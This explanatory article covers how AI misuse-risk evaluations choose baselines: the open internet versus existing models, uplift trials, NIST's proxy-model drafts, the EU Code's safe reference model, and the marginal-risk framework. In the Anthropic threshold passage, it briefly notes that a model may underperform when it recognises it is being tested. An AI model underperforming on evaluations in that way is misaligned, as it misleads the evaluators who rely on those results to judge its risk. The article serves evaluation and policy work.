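# Existing models or the open internet as the baseline for evaluating a new AI model

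## What is a new model compared with when its risk is evaluated?

Developers and outside evaluators test new AI models, usually before release, to find out whether they would make it easier to cause serious harm, such as by building a biological weapon or attacking a hospital's computers. The baseline is usually either what a person could already do with the open internet and no AI model, or what they could already do with an existing AI model whose abilities and dangers are fairly well understood. The choice can change the result a great deal, because a model that seems alarming compared with a search engine may add little risk beyond its predecessor.

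### Foundation models and their misuse

The models in question are foundation models, which developers train on broad data and people can use or adapt for many tasks. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) to emphasize that these models are central to what others build on them but incomplete. Their breadth makes misuse hard to foresee. A model that helps a student work out why a cell culture died may give the same help to someone with worse intentions, even if nobody designed it for either purpose.

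The main US guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), is still a draft. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wrote it. The draft defines misuse risk as the risk that someone will deliberately use a model to cause harm, which excludes accidents. "Risk" has its ordinary technical meaning, a combination of how probable a harm is and how bad it would be.

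That probability depends on many things besides the model. Serious harm usually takes a chain of tasks, as NIST points out, and a model may help with only a few of them. Others require a laboratory, materials or a means of distribution. Some malicious actors already have tools that serve them better than a foundation model would. Evaluators therefore start from a threat profile, which describes who might misuse the model, for which task, how, and with what harm. For example, a lone actor with little training (who) might try to grow a dangerous virus (the task) by asking a chatbot to diagnose failed laboratory steps (how), and cause an outbreak (the harm).

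Different actors can want the same capability. A criminal gang and a nation state would both like software that finds security holes automatically, but they would use it differently and they start with different skills and resources. Any comparison therefore depends on what the actor could already do. A state programme with professional virologists gains little from a model that explains standard technique, while a novice may gain a lot.

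### Measuring what a model adds

A capability evaluation tests what a model, or a person using it, can do. The cheapest kind is an automated benchmark, in which a computer gives the model hundreds or thousands of questions and marks the answers. Evaluators also set longer tasks, such as writing a full laboratory protocol, and have specialists judge the results. All of these tests depend heavily on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into getting the model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training. An evaluator who makes little effort may miss capabilities that a determined attacker would find.

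Yet a model can do well on such tests without making much difference to anyone. If it recites a dangerous procedure that a competent search would have found in ten minutes, it adds little. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) complain in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that reports on red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model, rarely measure what motivated people could have done with ordinary web search. They want evaluators to measure uplift instead.

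Uplift is how much better people perform a task with a model than a control group performs it without that model. In the summer of 2025, a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with the research group Active Site to measure uplift. They recruited 153 novices, randomly assigned them to a group with language models or a group with only the internet, and followed them through eight weeks of laboratory work (METR, 2026). Random assignment makes the control group useful because, if participants could choose, the keener ones might pick the model, and the effect of their keenness would be mistaken for the model's effect.

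Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so trials of this sort use a harmless substitute task, such as producing a safe biological agent with properties similar to a dangerous one's. NIST calls this a "safe proxy" task. It uses "proxy model" for something different, an already deployed model that stands in for the new model and may have similar capabilities.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents conflicting uses of the word "uplift" by leading organisations. Some mean any gain in human performance from access to AI, while others mean only gains at harmful tasks. OpenAI, which rarely used the term, meant changes in performance from one model version to the next. This use involves no human participants, and it also changes the baseline, the situation with which evaluators compare the new model's effect, to the earlier model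 version. "Small uplift" may therefore mean different things in different documents.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose evaluators randomly divide novices into three groups and give them all a harmless laboratory task. In this invented example, which ignores sampling error, 10% of the novices succeed with the internet alone, 25% with an existing model, A, and 28% with a new model, B.

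| Comparison | Difference in success rate | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|
| A against the internet | 15 percentage points | 2.5 |
| B against the internet | 18 percentage points | 2.8 |
| B against A | 3 percentage points | 1.12 |

B adds 18 percentage points over the internet and 3 over A. Both figures are correct, since A had already added 15 points over the internet. The 18-point figure shows how far AI has moved novices beyond search engines. The 3-point figure is more useful for deciding whether releasing B would change much while A remains available, but it applies only to people who can get A and use it for the task.

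The last column shows the measure that Vaccaro and colleagues prefer, which is the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it. A ratio of 1.0 means no uplift. The ratio is easy to understand and allows comparison between tasks that are scored differently, but it depends heavily on the denominator. If only 2% of the internet group had succeeded, the same 28% with model B would have counted as a fourteenfold uplift. If nobody in that group had succeeded, the ratio would have no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as infinite uplift that needs the closest scrutiny, because the model has enabled people to do something they could not do without it.

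Neither column measures risk. Suppose the laboratory task is one step in a longer process, and only one novice in twenty could complete the remaining physical steps, with or without AI. If success at the task is independent of success at the remaining steps, the share who complete the whole process rises from 0.5% with the internet to 1.4% with B. The ratio is still 2.8, but the difference falls from 18 percentage points to 0.9. How much that matters depends on how many people would try and what happens when one of them succeeds, and no uplift trial measures either.

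In the example, B's 28% success rate is an absolute result because it doesn't depend on how anything else performs, while the 18 and the 3 are relative results. According to NIST, an absolute result bears directly on real-world risk only when the test is close enough to real misuse, as when a model finds and exploits holes in real software. Other tests, such as capture-the-flag challenges (practice puzzles for hackers), mainly show how a model compares with another model or with people. If the novices' stand-in task is easier than the real task, all three success rates overestimate what attackers could do, but their order may well be the same there.

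### Evidence and baseline

Marginal risk is the risk a new model adds beyond what a stated baseline already allows. The baseline must be stated because published definitions permit more than one. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, described marginal risk relative to pre-existing technologies. A policy brief summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) gave two options, "relative to (a) closed models or (b) pre-existing technologies". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, included "existing models or other technologies" in a single definition.

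Practical guidance uses both existing models and the open internet as baselines. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which covers models whose weights anyone can download, recommends comparing a release with existing tools and with proprietary models, and adds that most evaluations still do not do so systematically. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes marginal risk as whatever a model adds to the risks "already within reach". A few years ago, the tools within reach were search engines and textbooks. They now include some very capable models, so a claim that a model has "low marginal risk" is incomplete unless its author names the baseline.

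Evaluators can use an existing model as a baseline, counting only the risk that a new model adds, or as evidence of how risky the new model is likely to be. NIST recommends both uses in the same document. It advises developers to forecast a planned model's capabilities by looking at how similar deployed models have performed and how people have misused them. In its biological example, laboratory trials have shown that one model provides substantial uplift, and a second model does much worse than the first on questions about laboratory troubleshooting. The second model's developer might then conclude that its risk is manageable. In its advice on risk assessment, NIST tells developers to account for the tools that malicious actors already have, including existing models, and to judge the new model's marginal risk relative to those.

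Evaluators can use model A as evidence of how dangerous B is likely to be, or as a baseline for judging how much worse things get if B arrives. They can also do both in one assessment. Suppose nobody has run the trial with B yet, but 25% of novices succeed with A and benchmark tests put B slightly ahead of A. Using A as evidence, the evaluators estimate that a little over 25% would succeed with B, which is more than 15 points above the rate with the internet. If they then ask what B adds to a world that already has A, they subtract A's 25% and are left with a few points. This difference contains no new information about people, because the evaluators estimated B's rate by adding the benchmark gap to A's result.

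Confusing an existing model's role as evidence with its role as a baseline matters most when that model is itself dangerous. If existing model A gives novices substantial help and new model B is about as capable, B probably gives them the same help, which is bad news when A is treated as evidence. With A as the baseline, the same finding is reassuring, because B adds little to what people can already do. Both readings are legitimate, but being no worse than A does not show that B is safe unless someone has separately shown that A's own risk is acceptable.

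Older AI models can also supply the evidence for an evaluation whose baseline is people working without AI. Vaccaro and colleagues observe that a large trial with human participants can take months, while new models appear much faster. They propose fitting a statistical model to past trials of older AI models, then using it to forecast a new model's uplift over that baseline from its scores on inexpensive benchmarks.

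Anthropic has used both kinds of comparison on successive Claude models. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), its trials with experts compared people who had the model with people who did not. The uplift ratio was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, just under a threshold of 2 fixed in advance. The next version, Opus 4.6, was reported to be slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and to make more critical errors. The inference that Opus 4.6 is also under the threshold is therefore only as reliable as its comparison with Opus 4.5. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that a model may underperform when it recognises that it is being tested, so the lower result may reflect poor elicitation rather than a weaker model.

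### "Base model"

In machine learning, a "base model" is usually the model produced by pre-training, the first and most computationally demanding stage of development, before further training turns it into, for example, a chatbot. Bengio and colleagues use the term this way. In a discussion of marginal risk, "base model" may instead mean the existing model that a new one is compared with. Someone might ask what a new model, B, adds "over the base model" and mean over A, a finished product, perhaps from another company. An engineer could easily think the question compares B with its own pre-trained version, which would give a different answer.

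The two senses sometimes coincide. For example, a team uses a base model as its baseline when it trains a pretrained model further on biology papers and measures what the extra training added. When the senses differ, "baseline" or "existing model" is the safer term.

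## What is a proxy model, and what makes one suitable?

A proxy model is an existing model that evaluators use as evidence about a new one. NIST has advised developers on choosing a proxy in two drafts of its misuse guidance, but it described proxies differently in each. In the July 2024 draft, a proxy was a model with known misuse risks. In the January 2025 draft, it was a model already in use whose capabilities may resemble the new one's. An old chatbot that researchers have studied for years might fit only the 2024 description, while a competitor's model released last week might fit only the 2025 one.

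### The 2024 draft

In July 2024, NIST told developers to measure a new model's dangerous capabilities directly, or to find a substitute measurement that supports reliable conclusions about them. One substitute was to compare the new model with a proxy, "an existing model with known misuse risks," by running both through a broad range of evaluations. If the two perform similarly, the proxy's capability evaluation results may be good enough to judge the new model's risk. If the comparison is inconclusive, or suggests that the new model may pose significant risk, the developer should test the new model's dangerous capabilities separately.

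Proxy comparison is a screening step. Suppose laboratory trials have found that an existing model gives novices almost no help in growing viruses, and a new model gets similar scores in virology, chemistry, programming and general reasoning. Its developer could reasonably skip a laboratory trial. If the new model scored well above the proxy in virology, the old trials would no longer be enough to justify skipping a new one.

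NIST also asked developers who used a proxy model to document the proxy, the evaluations that established comparability, the risk assessment for the proxy, and any other ways the two models might differ meaningfully. An outsider could use that record to check the whole argument.

The weak point is the word "known", because NIST didn't specify how much evidence makes a risk known, and the 2024 glossary has no entry for proxy models. A developer could offer a randomised trial with hundreds of participants, or a few benchmark scores. The known risk also didn't have to be low. The term "proxy model" applied only to testing a model that already existed. For forecasts made before training, developers were to look at "similar models" whose dangerous capabilities someone had already measured, but NIST didn't call these proxies in the draft.

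### The 2025 draft

The second draft of NIST's misuse-risk guidelines, announced in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, has a new glossary that defines proxy models as deployed models that "may have similar capabilities to the model" under assessment. This makes them the most relevant models for estimating that model's misuse risk. Developers now consult them at almost every stage.

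For the forecast made before training, NIST wants developers to find out how often people misuse the proxies, how useful those models are for harmful tasks, and how well their safeguards work. This information goes into the threat profiles and risk assessments for the new model. Where possible, developers should also check their forecasting by comparing their predictions about a proxy with what happened after its release.

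During testing, proxies help developers interpret scores. For example, three deployed models might score 40%, 55% and 70% on a hacking benchmark, and security firms might find that criminals make serious use only of the one that scored 70%. A new model's score of 72% would then be a warning, and a score of 38% would be mildly reassuring. A score of 60% would leave the developer unsure, because it falls between the scores of a model that criminals seriously use and one that they don't. If nobody knows how the proxies perform in the real world, NIST suggests testing them on harmful or dual-use tasks in a realistic setting. Before release, the developer uses its own measurements and what it has learned about the proxies' safeguards to estimate the remaining risk.

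The advantage over 2024 is evidence from actual use, which no laboratory can fully reproduce. NIST also advises developers to look at models that are much stronger or weaker than the planned one. For example, if a weaker model already poses a misuse risk, the developer should prioritize measuring that risk in the new model.

The definition in NIST's 2025 draft no longer requires a proxy's risk to be known. The draft still gives priority to proxies that are widely deployed and studied, and its appendix on chemical and biological misuse describes them as widely used models whose risks and capabilities "are better understood". These are only preferences, so a newly released model can still meet the glossary definition. Developers also have less to document. They record which proxies they used, for which capabilities, and how they expect the new model to differ, but the list no longer includes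 the proxy's own risk assessment or the evaluations that showed the models were comparable. NIST still calls for better tests when a test that takes few resources is inconclusive, but it no longer applies this rule specifically to proxy comparisons.

The 2025 description's deployment requirement also excludes some good candidates. An unreleased prototype may have been tested thoroughly and may be the model most similar to the new one. It would fit the 2024 description if its risks were known.

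Choosing a proxy before training is somewhat circular, because the developer needs a model with similar capabilities to predict the new model's capabilities. The developer has to guess from what it knows, such as the planned size, data and budget, and NIST asks it to estimate how uncertain that makes the forecast. The choice should therefore be provisional until the new model's test scores show whether the proxy was a good match.

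A developer that wants a defensible comparison would do best to combine 2024's known risk and fuller documentation with 2025's evidence from real use.

Neither draft is final. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, still lists the guidance as processing comments in *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, and shows no step since the consultation closed on 15 March 2025. President Trump had revoked the executive order behind the guidance five days after the second draft came out. The institute that wrote the guidance became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and went on to other work, including a draft on automated benchmarks that was open for comment until 31 March 2026 (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards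 for Super Intelligence, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. A final version doesn't look imminent, but the guidance was always voluntary, so developers can follow the draft as it stands.

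### When a proxy is enough

For chemical and biological risks, NIST considers detailed threat profiles necessary mainly when a model may advance the frontier of what malicious actors can do. In other cases, developers can typically use simpler methods, including comparison with proxy models.

Proxies work best when a similar model already exists. A model that goes well beyond all earlier ones has no close match, so its developer can only extrapolate. But developers can't know that a model is behind the frontier until they have compared it with something, so it makes sense to run the comparison first and turn to detailed threat profiles if the new model is more capable.

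The frontier here also includes only models that attackers can get, because NIST refers to capabilities "available to malicious actors". Suppose the best virology model is open only to vetted researchers. A somewhat weaker model that anyone can download might still give attackers new capabilities. Its developer should then compare it with the models attackers can already get, and may well need the detailed profiles after all.

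Proxy comparison can also replace dangerous experiments. NIST suggests it when direct laboratory evaluation isn't feasible, and considers it especially valuable for organisations with limited resources. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), in its comment *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, wanted proxy comparison and harmless stand-in tasks to replace laboratory work that closely matches real misuse. The Center feared that developers under pressure to confirm a worrying test result would carry out more "dual-use research of concern", meaning legitimate biology that others could readily turn to harm. Such tests on pathogens could also leave behind protocols that would help an attacker. The Center asked NIST to recommend against such tests outright.

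This argument is hard to fault for trials with dangerous pathogens. It is much weaker against trials with harmless substitutes, such as the METR and Active Site study of 153 novices. Someone has to run such trials, because otherwise no proxy's risk will ever be known. Developers can use the results of one good trial to evaluate several later models, but if they all relied on existing results and nobody ran new trials, they would all end up citing the same ageing results.

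### The EU's "safe reference model"

European guidance has a similar shortcut with stricter conditions. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can sign to help show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter covers systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. If a signatory's new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model" on one of these risks, the signatory can do less work on that risk. For example, it doesn't have to bring in independent external evaluators.

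To count as a safe reference model for a given risk, a model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or it has since completed the Code's full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office.
- The signatory has enough insight into its architecture, capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. The Code presumes this for the signatory's own models, and for others if the signatory has all the necessary information, including the parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training).
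- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risk is unacceptable.

The developer must then show that the new model is similarly safe or safer. It must foresee no materially different way in which the new model could lead to the harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error, although the developer may disregard minor capability gains that don't materially increase the risk. Finally, there must be no known difference between the models, such as in design or safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has increased. A developer that lacks information about the reference model must allow a safety margin wide enough to account for what it doesn't know. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months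 to find another or do the work it skipped.

The margin of error should be large enough to allow for luck but small enough that a real increase in capability would still fail. Suppose two equally capable models take ten benchmarks, and luck affects each result independently. The newer model has an even chance of scoring higher on any one benchmark, so its chance of scoring higher on none is one in 1,024. Without a margin, even an identical model would almost always fail a test that required it to score no higher on any benchmark.

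The Code improves on both NIST drafts by requiring the reference model's own risk to be acceptable. It is weaker where it admits models based on their release date. A model released before July 2025 needn't have gone through the full assessment, so it may count as safe only because nobody has reasonable grounds for alarm. This exception is becoming less useful, because a new model must score no higher than its reference, and models from early 2025 score low by current standards. It therefore mainly helps developers of weaker models.

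NIST prefers proxies that are widely deployed and studied, which are often well-known models from other companies. But the Code requires developers to have insight into the proxy, which favours their own earlier models or models whose parameters and design they can inspect.

### Choosing a proxy

A proxy is useful only if there is good evidence about its own risk, and that evidence must cover the threat profile being evaluated. Evidence that a model hasn't helped criminals write fraudulent emails doesn't show whether it would help novices grow a virus. NIST considers uplift studies generally more reliable than expert judgement as evidence of real-world capability, because they measure what people achieve with the model. But a small trial can't establish that a risk is low. If 20 novices use a model and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence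 level. With 150 novices and no successes, the limit falls to about 2%. Results also become outdated as users discover better prompts and tools, so an evaluator may need to retest the proxy with current methods.

Wide use helps because it exposes a model to more people, including some who are trying to misuse it, and wide study helps because some of the evidence then comes from outside the company selling it. How much the absence of reported harm tells us depends on the type of harm. If a deployed model were making phishing much easier, investigators would have thousands of chances to notice. But catastrophes can be too rare to show up in a short record. If misuse of a model would cause one disaster every ten years on average, there would be about an 82% chance of seeing none in two years, so two years without a disaster is poor evidence that the model is safe. An absence of reported misuse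 may also mean that attackers went undetected.

A single matching score is not enough to establish that two models have similar capabilities. Two models may do equally well on a biology exam while only one can read a photograph of a failed experiment or operate laboratory software. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security complained that NIST had said very little about whether general-purpose models can help non-experts use specialised biological AI models, which can design new sequences. Testing a proxy only on written questions provides no evidence of whether it can give that help. Similar training makes it more likely that two models resemble each other in ways nobody has tested. If one developer filtered virology papers out of the training data and the other added extra ones, the models may differ greatly on the tasks that matter.

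A proxy that is slightly stronger than the new model and known to be low-risk is more reassuring than an equally capable one, because it leaves some room for error. A weaker low-risk proxy is much less reassuring, since the new model's extra capability may be what a novice was missing.

Access and safeguards need to be comparable because both affect how much misuse occurs. People may rarely misuse a model because it can't help them, or because its owner blocks dangerous requests and bans the accounts that send them. In the second case, a developer can infer little from the model's good record about a new model that anyone can download and modify. Evaluators can compare the two models first without safeguards, to learn about capability, and then as users would encounter them. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposed that uplift trials include groups using versions of a model with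 different levels of safeguarding. If a proxy had been tested this way, evaluators could separate what the model can do from what its safeguards prevent.

The proxy must also stay the same for as long as people rely on it. Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name, or withdraw it. Evaluators then can't run next year's benchmark on both models, because the version that produced the old results is no longer available. NIST doesn't list a fixed version as a requirement in either draft, although in both it asks for enough detail to reproduce each evaluation. A downloaded model is ideal for this purpose, but an archived copy will do if evaluators can access it.

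If the developer argues that the new model is no worse than the proxy, someone must have judged the proxy's own risk acceptable. This isn't necessary if the proxy serves only as evidence. The judgement can also become outdated, for example if the proxy goes from a thousand users to a hundred million.

These requirements conflict because evidence and independent study take time to accumulate, and meanwhile new models become less similar to the proxy. Developers also have a stake in which proxy is chosen. A developer that tests five possible proxies and reports only the most flattering comparison can make almost any model look ordinary. Naming the proxy before the results come in would prevent this.

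### Three invented candidates

Suppose a company is about to release a model called Osprey 2 through its own monitored service. It worries that novices could use the model to solve problems in a virology laboratory. Osprey 2 scores 66% on a benchmark of laboratory troubleshooting. The company considers three proxies. Heron is old and well studied. Kestrel is a rival's recent model that hardly anyone has tested. Osprey 1 is the direct predecessor of Osprey 2.

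| | Heron | Kestrel | Osprey 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 3 years | 6 weeks | 8 months |
| Evidence of uplift | Trials with 400 novices, no detectable uplift | None | Trial with 60 novices, little measured uplift |
| Use and outside study | Extensive | Growing use, few studies | Wide use, some studies |
| Troubleshooting score | 41% | 68% | 63% |
| Training | Older methods, published | Undisclosed | Close to Osprey 2 |
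| Access and safeguards | Anyone can download it | Rival's monitored service | Same as Osprey 2 |
| Version | Permanently fixed | Rival may change it | Archived copy |
| Own risk judged acceptable | Yes | Not yet assessed | Yes |

The best evidence is on Heron, but Heron is a much weaker model than Osprey 2, which scores 25 points higher. Heron's trials don't rule out that those 25 points are what novices need. Heron meets NIST's 2024 description of a proxy, since its risks are known, but it would fail the broad test of similarity that comes next. Even if Heron qualified as a safe reference model under the EU Code, Osprey 2 would not qualify as similarly safe. Heron is still useful as a reference point, because if the company designs a new benchmark, it can run Heron on it to learn what score corresponds to no detectable uplift.

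Kestrel has the closest benchmark score and easily meets the 2025 glossary's definition. But the match would tell the company almost nothing about danger, because nobody knows how dangerous Kestrel is. The rival is secretive about Kestrel's training, so it is hard to tell whether the similarity extends beyond the benchmark, and an update could suddenly end it. The company should keep watching for reports of misuse. If someone runs a good trial, Kestrel may become the best proxy of the three within months.

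Osprey 1 is the best choice for now because the company knows how it trained both models and can test them under identical conditions. But the trial is weaker evidence than the table suggests. If 4 of the 30 novices with Osprey 1 succeeded, against 3 of the 30 without it, the difference would be about 3 percentage points. With so few people, though, the result would also be compatible with an increase of about 20 points. So "little measured uplift" doesn't mean that the uplift is known to be small. Before relying on Osprey 1, the company should enlarge the trial, which would improve the evidence for Osprey 2 and perhaps for later models.

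The benchmark has a similar problem. If it has 300 questions, chance could easily explain the 3-point gap between Osprey 1 and Osprey 2, but the true gap could also be about 10 points. To use the EU shortcut, the company would need a more precise comparison or a convincing argument that the gain is minor and doesn't materially increase the risk. It would also need to have put Osprey 1, which came out after July 2025, through the Code's full assessment.

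If the company decided to let people download Osprey 2, Osprey 1 would be a much weaker proxy. Eight months without serious incidents behind a monitored service would be little evidence about a model whose safeguards users can remove. The company could still compare what the two models can do without safeguards, but it would have to use Heron for evidence of how people behave with a model they fully control.

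## What does comparison with the open internet measure?

A proxy model is always another AI model, whereas the open-internet baseline leaves AI out. Its appeal comes from a thought that occurs to many people when a chatbot has told a tester something alarming, which is that anyone could have looked it up. In full, the argument has three premises:

1. A model adds to the risk of misuse only if it gives an actor something that the actor couldn't otherwise get.
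2. Much of the dangerous information that models provide is already online.
3. The actors in question could find that information, recognise that it is right and use it without the model.

If all three premises are true, a model adds no risk by providing the information. People seldom state the third premise, but the argument fails without it, because instructions don't help a novice who can't find or follow them.

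A trial with an internet-only control group tests whether a model helps one kind of person do one task better than they could with the internet alone. If people with the model do no better than the control group, its answers either didn't help or contained only what they could have found or worked out without it.

### The marginal-risk framework

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues turned this reasoning into a procedure for open models, whose weights anyone can download. They wanted to clear up disputes like one over pathogens that might cause a pandemic. One group of researchers had found that open language models could give accurate information about these pathogens, and another had pointed out that the same information was on the internet. Both were right, but neither finding shows whether the models made an attack more likely.

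An analyst who uses the framework takes six steps for each type of misuse:

1. Draw up a threat profile that includes the attackers' resources.
2. Establish how much risk of this misuse exists without open models.
3. Establish what already protects people against it, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given the existing risk and defences.
5. Work out how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, perhaps with the help of AI.
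6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The comparison happens at step 4. A model that repeats biology facts from Wikipedia duplicates an existing risk. A model that writes phishing emails may add little risk if the filters that catch human-written phishing also catch the model's emails.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to automated searches for security holes in software and to fake sexual images of real people. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches to be low. Attackers already had tools for this, including "fuzzers", which feed a program many odd inputs until something breaks, and defenders could run the same tools first. The researchers also knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. They judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images to be considerable and hard to defend against. Older tools already caused harm, since people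 had long used Photoshop and a single bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But users could adapt open image models to depict a specific person, and people with no skill could then use the adapted models, sometimes on a phone.

People could already do both of these things with older technology, but the conclusions were opposite because the new models differed in how much easier they made each one, and for whom. Evaluators who find that something was already possible therefore still need to measure how much easier a new model makes it, and for whom.

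The software result also shows why the last step matters, because it depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models wouldn't dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. By September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its Astra model could discover new security holes and work out attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems without step-by-step direction. Astra isn't an open model, so this doesn't refute a judgement about open models in 2024, but anyone repeating that judgement today would need to redo the comparison.

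Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from voice-cloning scams to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They noted that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily flawed, but it can't show on its own that open models increase the risk to society. They thought much of the disagreement over open models arose because studies had covered different steps.

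They acknowledged several limits. The framework doesn't weigh the risk of releasing a model against the benefits, so it can't determine whether the model should be released. It also covers only known types of misuse, which limits any comparison with existing tools, because an evaluator can't measure how well people manage a task with a search engine if nobody has thought of the task.

### Whether released models count

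Kapoor and colleagues allowed baselines other than the internet, including closed models, older technologies "or other relevant reference points". The baseline could even be hypothetical. For example, an analyst could compare publishing a model's weights with offering the same model through a monitored service. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming the monitored service would be safe, since users can get around its safeguards.

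The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, used a narrower definition in its July 2024 report on open models. It defined marginal risks as those "unique to the deployment" of powerful open models "relative to risks from other existing technologies". The word "unique" is a poor fit because open models could greatly increase a risk that other technologies also pose. The definition also doesn't specify whether a closed chatbot is an "existing technology", though the agency's stated purpose suggests that it is. The NTIA wanted to avoid restrictions on open models that were "unduly stricter than alternative systems" with a similar balance of benefits and risks, and closed models are the obvious alternative.

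Several groups raised the matter when NIST asked for comments on its first draft that summer. In the draft, NIST had told developers to estimate how much a model would help an actor compared with alternatives "such as other machine learning models and digital tools". The Frontier Model Forum (2024), an industry-supported non-profit, welcomed this and asked whether NIST meant marginal risk. The Forum noted that both AI systems and search engines can retrieve dangerous information, and concluded that evaluators should compare a model with what people can find through online search. It considered this approach appropriate for major threats to public safety, such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not for every risk. It argued that harmful bias in an AI system matters more than whether the system's rivals are a little better or worse.

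Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (2024) wanted NIST to go further. Its comment defined marginal risk as the risk a model adds beyond that of "already-released models as well as existing technology". In its biological example, evaluators should compare language models with what people can find through search engines and Wikipedia. The definition is much more demanding than the internet-only baseline this example suggests, because a new model has marginal risk only if it adds to the risk from search engines, Wikipedia and every model already released.

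CITP also pointed out that giving an old model more computing time, or building task-specific software around it, might add as much offensive capability as a new generation of models would. An evaluator who takes this into account has to test the existing model with these improvements, which raises the baseline again and makes the new model's contribution look even smaller.

The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions that promotes open AI, told NIST that there was a "growing consensus" behind marginal risk. Support was wide, but some of it came from three people who had written the 2024 framework together, with many others. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan signed the Princeton comment, and Rishi Bommasani signed a comment from Stanford HAI (2024), which urged NIST not to discourage open releases "absent evidence of marginal risk". People who agree about marginal risk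 may still disagree about the baseline, as the Forum's example and the Princeton definition show.

### Finding information and using it

Of the three premises, the claim that dangerous information is already online is the safest to assume but also the least informative. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main document on severe risks, notes that basic information about nuclear weapon design is public. But a working weapon also takes classified expertise, fissile material and specialised equipment, so a chatbot that repeated the public information would bring almost nobody closer to building one.

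In biology, more of the difficulty lies in skills that a model might supply. Suppose growing a virus takes 20 steps, and the instructions for each are somewhere online. A novice has to find them among thousands of papers, choose between contradictory versions, and notice which details the writers left out because every trained biologist knows them. If the cells die at step 12, a search engine can find general pages about cell death, but a good model can use a photograph and the novice's answers to its questions to suggest the most likely mistake in that particular experiment, which no web page describes.

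OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with Californian and European rules, divides weapons risks into three tiers. In the lowest tier, a model gives minimal advantage over public information or search engines, or a minor boost to experts. In the middle tier, it can meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. Examples include providing information that a non-specialist would struggle to find on the open internet, and giving accurate advice that lets the user fix problems. But the examples for the lowest tier also include troubleshooting "common failure modes" and step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. A model that helps users fix common laboratory mistakes could therefore be in either tier, depending on who is using it and how often the advice works. Evaluators have to measure what users achieve with the model,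 because a list of topics it can discuss isn't enough to place it in a tier.

Models can also do the work themselves. CITP contrasts a model that writes about hacking techniques with a system that finds and exploits software vulnerabilities on its own. The first can fairly be compared with a web search, since both produce text for a person to use, but the second replaces a skilled worker. An internet-only control group is still possible for the second system, but the people in it would need the skill to do the job or the money to hire someone, which matters much more than how many pages about hacking they can find.

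Kapoor and colleagues offer counterarguments. They cite two early-2024 studies in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in getting the information needed for a biological attack. They add that access to information may not be the main barrier, and that defences may be better placed at later stages, when an attacker has to obtain materials or carry out the attack. This is a good argument against worrying about models that only recite facts. It doesn't apply to models that help with those later stages, and evidence about early-2024 models can't rule out that today's models do.

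The first premise is also too strict in saying "couldn't otherwise get". Almost anyone could learn virology in ten years, so the premise should ask whether people would, and how much time and money it would take. OpenAI's definition handles this better than most definitions of marginal risk. For OpenAI to track a risk closely, one condition is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker couldn't cause it at the same scale and for the same cost with existing tools and no frontier AI. Under this test, a model that cut the cost of an attack from $1 million to $1,000 would count as adding a risk, even though rich attackers could always afford the attack. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, which OpenAI credits as a source for its criteria, partly inspired this condition.

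A model can also give an actor privacy that they couldn't otherwise get. Someone who searches for a pathogen leaves a record with the search company, while someone who runs a downloaded model on a home computer may leave none. Two sources can therefore give identical answers but differ in risk, and an evaluation that compares only the answers will miss the difference.

### AI answers on the web

The internet-only baseline is harder to describe than it used to be. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) recommends judging the impact of foundation models in search against existing web search, but web search has since come to include foundation models. Major search engines show AI-written answers above their links, so a participant who has promised not to use AI may have read one before deciding to ignore it.

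Evaluators can block chatbot websites and hide the AI answers in search results, but they can't reliably remove AI-written text from the rest of the internet. Bloggers write articles with chatbots, and people paste chatbot answers into forums, so a participant who asks a forum for help with a failed experiment may get a reply copied from a model.

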